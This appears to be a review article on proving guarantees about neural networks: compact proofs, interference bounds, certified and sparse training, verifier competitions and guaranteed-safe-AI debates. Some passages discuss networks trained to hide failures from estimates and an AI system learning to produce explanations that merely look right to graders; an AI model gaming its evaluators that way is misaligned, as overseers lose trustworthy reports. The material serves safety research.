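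The reply even covers moderate changes in the input distribution. If no input becomex more than r times as likely as before, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of r. With r = 1,000, a network that failed on one input in a million would fail on at most one in a thousand. But an attacker who submits the same bad input every time raises its probability from almost nothing to 1, which makes r so large that the original failure rate no longer gives a useful bound.

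The reply also depends on knowing the input distribution. The method for random networks needs a formula for that distribution, and there is no formula for the text that people type into a language model. A sample of past text can be used instead, but it may not resemble future text.

Heuristic arguments can also fail if someone has tampered with the network. A person who knows which connections an estimate ignores could train a network to hide a failure in them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list adversarially chosen networks as an open problem, and think an estimator would probably need information about how the weights were chosen. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator that is robust to adversaries, but nobody has built such an estimator yet.

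Wu and Hilton suggest a way for an average-case estimate to cover inputs that an attacker chooses. They would use a distribution that gives every input the model might receive some probability, however small, and then estimate how often the model fails catastrophically on inputs drawn from it. If the failure rate is lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input causes a catastrophic failure.

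That would be a worst-case guarantee, but the estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish a single failure from none. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so this means distinguishing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹⁴ from zero. The presumption of independence can't do this, because it gives most events a small positive probability whether or not they happen. Christiano and colleagues give an example with the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Their argument gives a probability of about 63% that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't settle whether such an input exists.

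## Can a network be trained so that its interference is easy to bound?

Training can solve part of the problem by shrinking noise that serves no function, and choosing the feature directions by a formula makes the remaining interference easy to bound. But nobody appears to have published an attempt to fine-tune a network for a compact proof. The evidence comes from methods that researchers developed for other purposes, such as resisting attacks, and the method that simplifies networks most produces networks that take far more compute to run.

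### Shrinking the noise that does nothing

Gross told Filan in early 2025 that he was advising projects on this first option, which is to continue training the network with a penalty on whatever the explanation leaves out. The penalty could be the proof's error bound, which training can lower like any other loss because it is computed from the weights.

The Max-of-K network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely shows how much such training might achieve. Its shortest proof bounds the attention error at 97, compared with 6.9 for one step in token size. The bound is proportional to the size of each of the four leftover matrices, so cutting just the query and key leftovers to a quarter of their size would lower it to about 6. If training removed those two leftovers, the error term would be zero. Gross thinks replacing the QK circuit with its single dominant piece would even improve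 the network's performance.

The proved accuracy would then rise from 31.6% to at most about 70%, because that is the proof's bound even with exact attention scores.

The other two leftovers belong to the token embeddings, which the copying circuit also reads. Shrinking them would probably reduce the right answer's lead, so the training loss would work against the penalty. For this kind of interference, Gross proposed arranging the features differently.

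### Choosing the directions by a formula

Checking random directions takes a lot of computation because every pair has to be compared. If the directions follow a formula, a mathematical argument can bound every overlap at once. The following classical construction uses a prime number, here 499, and gives 249,001 directions in 998 dimensions.

Label each feature with two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 498. For each x from 0 to 498, its direction has two entries, the cosine and the sine of the angle 2π(ax² + bx)/499, both divided by √499. Every direction then has length 1. The inner product of two directions whose labels differ by u and v is

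(1/499) Σₓ cos(2π(ux² + vx)/499)

If u is zero, the angles are spread evenly around the circle and the cosines cancel exactly, so the directions are perpendicular. If u isn't zero, the inner product is at most 1/√499, or about 0.045, for the following reason:

1. Draw each term as an arrow of length 1 at its angle. The sum of the cosines is the horizontal part of the arrows' total, so it can't exceed the total's length.
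2. The squared length of the total is the sum, over all pairs x and y, of the cosine of the angle between their arrows.
3. Group the pairs by t = x − y, counting modulo 499. Within a group, the angle is 2π(2uty + ut² + vt)/499. If t isn't zero, this angle runs evenly around the circle as y varies, so the group adds up to zero.
4. Only the 499 pairs with x = y remain, and each contributes 1. The total therefore has length √499.

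Compare this with the earlier example of 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A feature counts as active if its reading is above 0.5.

| | Random directions | Directions from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Largest overlap | about 0.2 | at most 0.045 |
| Operations to check 100,000 directions | 5 × 10¹² | a few times 10⁸ |
| Active features for which coherence proves every reading correct | 2 | 11 |
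| Dimensions needed to prove this for 20 active features | about 60,000 | about 3,200 |

The checker only has to compare each entry with the formula, which takes roughly ten thousand times less computation than comparing all pairs of directions. An approximate match still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. If every trained direction lies within 0.01 of its formula, the overlaps stay below 0.065, and the guarantee covers 7 active features, compared with 11 for an exact match. This guarantee holds for every combination of that many features, including one that an attacker chooses.

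No set of 100,000 directions in 998 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.032, so the formula is within a factor of 1.4 of the best possible. Interference remains, and with 20 active features in 998 dimensions it could cause errors. Shi and colleagues explain that a certificate based on coherence needs a width that grows with the square of the number of active features, even with the best choice of directions.

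It is also unclear how to impose such directions on a network. A designer can fix the token embeddings before training because the tokens are known in advance. But most features form during training, and nobody can assign a direction to a feature before knowing what it is. Fixed directions might also reduce performance, because the formula does not take into account which features occur together. In toy models that Shi and colleagues review, features that often occur together can help to reconstruct one another when their directions overlap, and features that rarely occur together can have opposite directions with little loss of performance.

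### Adding noise on purpose

A third proposal is to add random noise to the activations between layers, both in training and in use. The network then has to learn mechanisms that work despite the noise, and anything much smaller than the noise can't matter.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every dimension, and the leftover terms shift an activation by at most σ/10. The noisy activation then has almost the same distribution with or without the shift, so the probability of any later event, including a wrong answer, differs by at most 4 percentage points. Later layers can't magnify this difference, because they receive only the noisy activation. Errors from successive layers therefore add up instead of multiplying, so ten layers with shifts of σ/100 change the probability of a wrong answer by at most 4 points.

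The guarantee applies only if the noise stays on when the network is in use. Training also needs a limit on the size of the activations, since otherwise the signals and the leftover interference could both grow so large that the noise became irrelevant. A proof still has to show that the leftover interference is small at each layer.

Noise at a tolerable level can't hide the interference that active features cause. In the earlier example with 20 active features, noise ten times larger than the typical interference would have a standard deviation of 1.4, which would hide the signal of 1 as well. The proposal therefore helps with idle numbers, as fine-tuning does, but not with the work of other circuits. It might even increase the mixing of features, since noise can keep several features on the same neuron in toy models.

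### Training against attacks

Another way to reduce interference is to store fewer features. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to raise its error, sometimes has this effect. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that it lowered the number of features per dimension in toy models. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggested that this happens because the network drops the features that attacks can easily disrupt.

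Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. He trained some of them adversarially, with half of the loss coming from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. In one experiment, he made 30 of the features strong by multiplying their values by 6, and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried. The network with ordinary training dropped no features at the two highest levels.

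Storing 30 features instead of 100 in 20 dimensions makes a large difference to a proof. If the feature directions have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to 0.5 with 30 features and 4 with 100.

The drawback is that the network loses the 70 features, and Elimadi doesn't report how much worse it became on clean inputs. The decline was probably small on this data, because the weak features account for only about 0.3% of the total squared signal. They were also easy to attack, because the attacks had a length of around 1 and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could overwrite one completely. The sparsity levels came from the range in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had worse interference than the others, but the printed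 formula measures overlaps between the 20 dimensions, not between the 100 features.

In other networks, the effect can reverse. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimated the number of features in image classifiers ranging from a single layer to ResNet-18, a standard deep network, and varied the strength of adversarial training. As the networks' capacity increased, adversarial training shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it. Adversarial training may therefore cause a large network to store more features, which would make a compact proof harder.

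### Training on the bound itself

Certified training minimises a proved bound on a network's worst case, which is close to what fine-tuning for a compact proof would do. Adversarial training, by contrast, only tests the network against the attacks someone has found. The bound in certified training usually comes from interval propagation. If every input to a layer with weights W can change by up to ε, the layer's outputs can change by up to |W|ε, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026). The method carries these ranges through the network and checks whether the right answer still scores highest.

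Like the triangle inequality, this method ignores cancellation. Training on the bound penalises weights that rely on cancellation, so the bound becomes reasonably tight while remaining quick to compute.

Interval training works on easy data. In *Veriphi* (2026), networks trained this way reached a verified accuracy of 78% on handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.08, which was 15% better than adversarial training. On small colour photographs, interval training gave almost no verified accuracy, while adversarial training reached 94% for changes of up to 0.001. Certified training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

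A related method, from *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024), trains neurons to stay either on or off for all inputs close to a given one. A ReLU that never switches within a group of inputs is linear on that group, so a checker can multiply out the matrices on either side of it. If 27 of the 32 neurons in a layer never switch, the other five allow at most 32 on/off patterns, compared with 4.3 billion if all 32 could switch. Networks trained this way remained easy to verify as the allowed change in the input grew, while those trained with other methods didn't.

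All of these certificates cover small regions around individual images. Nobody seems to have applied the same training to the large groups of inputs that a compact proof uses. A neuron that stayed on or stayed off across an entire group might be of little use to the network.

### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the weights much more drastically in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

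They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network (the circuit) that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

Fewer connections should also make worst-case bounds tighter, because the triangle inequality overstates the typical size of a sum of 1,000 random errors by a factor of about 32, compared with a factor of only 2 for a sum of four.

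The circuit for closing strings uses two neurons and two attention channels, which have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The explanation accounts for 9 of them. A proof would have to bound the other 32, along with anything the rest of the network adds to the output. A proof would be harder for the circuit that counts nested brackets, because its six channels have 283 connections and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

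The researchers understood the bracket circuit well enough to predict its failures. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging over all the tokens so far, so a long enough list dilutes the signal, and the model closes a nested list with the wrong number of brackets. Similarly capable ordinary models make the same mistake. A proof that covered long lists would have to account for this failure, but the average loss on short lists would not reveal it.

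Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but they still think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

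Sparsity doesn't eliminate superposition. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons and channels that were also used for other things, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally useful. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

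### Is a proof about the altered network any use?

A proof about an altered network does not apply to the original. Extending it would require a bound on the difference between the two networks, which consists largely of the terms the alteration removed. Sampling could show that the two nearly always agree, but it could just as easily measure the original's accuracy directly.

Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. This is evidence that the two models represent some things similarly,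 but it does not bound how far their outputs can differ.

The alternative is to deploy the altered network. Gross expects no useful compact proofs for large models as companies deploy them today, beyond merging a few nearly identical inputs. He is more hopeful about uses where the stakes are high enough for people to accept a costly change to the model. He sees no fundamental obstacle there but expects the work to be very difficult. He would go beyond fine-tuning and extract what the model has learned, then have an AI write a new program that works on the same principles but is easier to prove things about.

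Whether it is reasonable to change a network to make its interference easier to bound depends on how much the change harms performance or increases computation. Removing the idle attention weights from a Max-of-K network would probably do no harm. In the group networks that fit the explanation proposed for them, replacing all the trained weights with idealised ones even lowered the loss. But a hundredfold increase in computation would rule out most commercial uses, and for language models, no published method between these extremes has produced a compact proof.

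## What can verification based on interpretability guarantee today?

Verification based on interpretability can guarantee the average accuracy of one-layer toy networks. It can also guarantee that a stripped-down version of a small image classifier behaves like the original near a few images. Conventional verifiers, which need no explanation of how the network works, handle much larger models, but each certificate usually covers a tiny region of inputs.

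| Kind of guarantee | Property | Largest model | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof, attention only | Average accuracy is at least b | One layer, one attention head | All 64²⁰ sequences of twenty numbers |
| Compact proof, with ReLUs | Average accuracy is at least b | One layer, 128 neurons | All 14,400 pairs of group elements |
| Conventional verifier, image network | The answer stays the same | 138 million parameters | Small changes to one image |
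| Conventional verifier, transformer | The answer stays the same | 76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel of one image |
| Certified circuit | The circuit's output stays close to the network's | 72 convolutional filters | Small changes to three images |

### How far conventional verifiers reach

Researchers compare conventional verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how thirteen tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that should hold throughout the region. The tool has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

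α,β-CROWN encloses the possible values of each neuron between two linear functions and carries these bounds through the network. If the final bound is too loose, it splits the problem, for instance into one case where a particular ReLU is on and one where it is off, and tries again on each. The number of cases can double with every split. The general problem is NP-hard, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. They never certify a false property, but they may fail to settle a true one.

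The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Transformers are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties for two vision transformers, although these had at most three layers and 76,000 parameters, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation with a simpler operation. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the transformers' designers had removed the images that a simple method could already verify.

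Verifiers can cover a whole input space if it has few dimensions. One set of twelve problems concerned control systems with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. For six of the problems, α,β-CROWN proved that a safety condition held in every state within the stated limits, and for the other six it found violations.

The closest problem to a language task was a set of 1,080 questions about classifying sentences, such as whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The certificate covers every list inside a box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence, but it applies only to the classifier, not to the language model.

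These tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen, including the winner. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties. The competition cannot check this well, because it penalises a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had left out images for which an attack succeeded.

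Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that someone else can check. Such proofs may become more important as AI writes more of the verifiers. Webbe and Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, though the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

Compact proofs aren't fully machine-checked. Gross told Filan that the general argument, which shows that the computed bound holds for any weights, exists only on paper, though someone could write it in a proof assistant.

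### Certifying a circuit

Interpretability researchers usually test a circuit on sample inputs, with zero or mean ablation of everything outside it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used α,β-CROWN to certify that a circuit stays faithful over a continuous region. For a network G and a circuit C, the property is

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

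The region consists of small balls around three images of the same kind. To check the property, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They start with the whole network as the circuit and go through its components one at a time, removing a component if the verifier can still certify the property without it.

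They compared these circuits with ones found in the same way but tested only on sampled inputs. In the table, "robust" means that the circuit stayed within δ throughout the region.

| Task | Components in the network | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Components in certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
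| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the circuits that passed the usual test failed for some slightly different input, and making them robust took only one to three extra components on average. The certificates take a lot of compute even for networks this small, whereas finding a sampled circuit took less than a second.

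A second property is a local version of pessimal ablation. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's when the parts outside the circuit are set to any values they take somewhere in the region. On the small photographs, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and a circuit that contains nine tenths of a network explains little about it. The worst-case test isn't the only reason for their size, because circuits found by setting the other filters to zero or to their averages were almost as large.

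Compact proofs use an explanation to reduce the computation needed for verification. Circuit certification instead uses a verifier to make the explanation more trustworthy, and the verifier has to handle a problem larger than the original network. Certifying circuits therefore can't extend verification to problems the verifier couldn't already handle. The certificate also doesn't show what the components compute, or that the network's answer is right.

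*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that a slightly different dataset may lead to a different circuit. It uses randomised smoothing, which here means making many random changes to the dataset and taking the most common decision on whether to include each component. With a stated confidence, that decision stays the same for any dataset within a certain number of edits of the original. This guarantee covers the method for finding circuits and doesn't bound the network's behaviour.

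GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is the largest language model for which these 2026 papers report certificates. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's predicted next token stays the same when the numbers representing its input change by up to 0.002. It certified this for 40% of 50 samples. Text consists of separate tokens, so changes this small probably can't turn the input into a different text.

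These certificates also depend on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 gave a higher rate of 54%, but some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, they found no false certificates in 450 tests on 150 different samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model. If those samples are independent, this rules out a failure rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. That is good evidence for the method, but a certificate that relies on an experimentally chosen safety factor isn't a proof.

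### From guarantee to score

A compact proof can be used to guarantee that a network performs well or to measure how good an explanation of the network is. Gross told Filan that his project began with the first aim and "morphed" into the second because proofs about networks are very hard to get. Current interpretability is far from sufficient to guarantee performance.

He continued for two reasons. Trying to write a proof shows researchers which parts of a network they don't understand, such as the nonlinear steps, which is useful even if the proof never succeeds. Also, AI systems may soon do much of the work of interpreting networks, and someone will have to grade the results.

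Gross's example was OpenAI's early work on using one GPT model to label the neurons of another. He found it hard to tell how far to trust the labels. If a powerful system is rewarded for explanations that look right to people or pass a fixed set of tests, it may learn to produce explanations that do only that. This is Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems try to maximise it. A compact proof graded on length and tightness is harder to game, because a mistaken explanation leads to a weak bound.

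It is also hard to raise the grade by testing a few easy cases. With as much computation as the cubic Max-of-K proof uses, brute force could check only about four sequences. Gross argues more generally that nobody can find a reasonably short proof without understanding the network. The only evidence for this so far comes from the toy networks, and an AI might find a short proof that relies on facts about the weights that no person can follow. The grade would still be valid, but people would have to work out what the AI had understood.

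Filan also pointed out that average accuracy is the wrong quantity to bound if the concern is a small chance of something terrible. A complete explanation of how a network fails on one input in a million could raise the bound on its accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Gross suggested giving those inputs more weight or bounding the number of failures, though the bounds might be much worse.

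### Is a proof a fair score?

*Evaluating Explanations* uses the philosophy of science to argue for compact proofs. It begins with the two conflicting accounts of the group networks, both of which had looked valid. To choose between such accounts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect properties that philosophers consider signs of a true explanation and define each mathematically. Accuracy, for example, is the probability of the observations if the explanation is true. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts the observations together than one at a time.

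Several of these properties have a counterpart in a proof. A tighter bound is a kind of accuracy, and a shorter proof is a kind of simplicity. An explanation is "hard to vary" if no small change to it improves the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. Adding a special case to a proof for every awkward input would raise the bound slightly but lengthen the proof.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods and found that current methods often neglect simplicity and the ability to connect different observations. They concluded that compact proofs are promising because they take many such properties into account. Jaburi had worked on the proofs for the group networks, so the paper isn't an outside assessment. It also leaves open how to trade proof length against tightness, for example whether an explanation that gives a bound of 70% is better than one that gives 60%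 with a tenth of the computation.

A more serious objection is that noise lowers an explanation's score even when the explanation was not meant to cover that noise. In the Max-of-K networks, the score dropped because the leftover attention weights were hard to bound, although the description of the head was as accurate as before.

The objection is partly right, but leaving something out of an explanation usually implies that the omitted part doesn't matter, which is a claim about the network that can be false. A score based only on what the explanation covers would have missed the useful second frequency in the modular addition networks.

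One remedy is to report separately the idealised network's margin and the bound on how far the real network can differ from it. A large margin with a loose bound would suggest that the description is useful but that what it leaves out is hard to bound. A small margin would suggest a fault in the description. Another remedy is to compare explanations of the same network at the same proof length, since some of the noise would affect them all.

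### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, which covers much more than accuracy. The approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model predicts. A compact proof has the same form on a tiny scale, with a distribution of inputs as the world and correct answers as the specification.

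Critics doubt that the approach can cover the harms people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world rather than the world, and that many serious threats involve systems too complex to model well enough. The world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can safely allow for more than could really happen. But if it allows for too much, even a safe system will fail to get a certificate. The same thing happens when a proof about a network allows for interference that never occurs.

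Specifying the property is also difficult. The competition's specifications are numerical conditions, such as one output staying larger than the others or a vehicle staying within limits. Nobody has a comparable formula for "the model doesn't deceive its user". Interpretability might help by identifying a feature for deception, and the specification could then require that feature's reading to stay low. The proof would have to bound the interference in that reading. It would guarantee honesty only if the feature corresponded to deception in every case.

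Even with a clear specification, the number of possible inputs to a language model makes verification hard. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query a model may have to try every string up to the maximum length. It concludes that practical verification needs a more structured set of inputs, such as the strings that fit a simple pattern. This argument doesn't rule out compact proofs, because they use the model's weights as well as its outputs. The proofs for sequences of twenty numbers already cover far more inputs than anyone could try.

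The paper also argues against a common alternative, limiting how strongly a network can respond to any change in its input. Such limits become more pessimistic with each layer, and they prevent the sharp attention that some algorithms need, including the one in the Max-of-K networks.

Much of the guaranteed safe AI programme could go ahead without proofs about a large model's internals. The model could write a controller or a program, and a verifier could check that output instead of the model, as α,β-CROWN did for some of the small control systems. Gross's suggestion of having an AI rewrite what a model has learned is similar. This approach works best when a small program can do the task and someone can specify it precisely, and neither is true of a general-purpose assistant that gives people advice.
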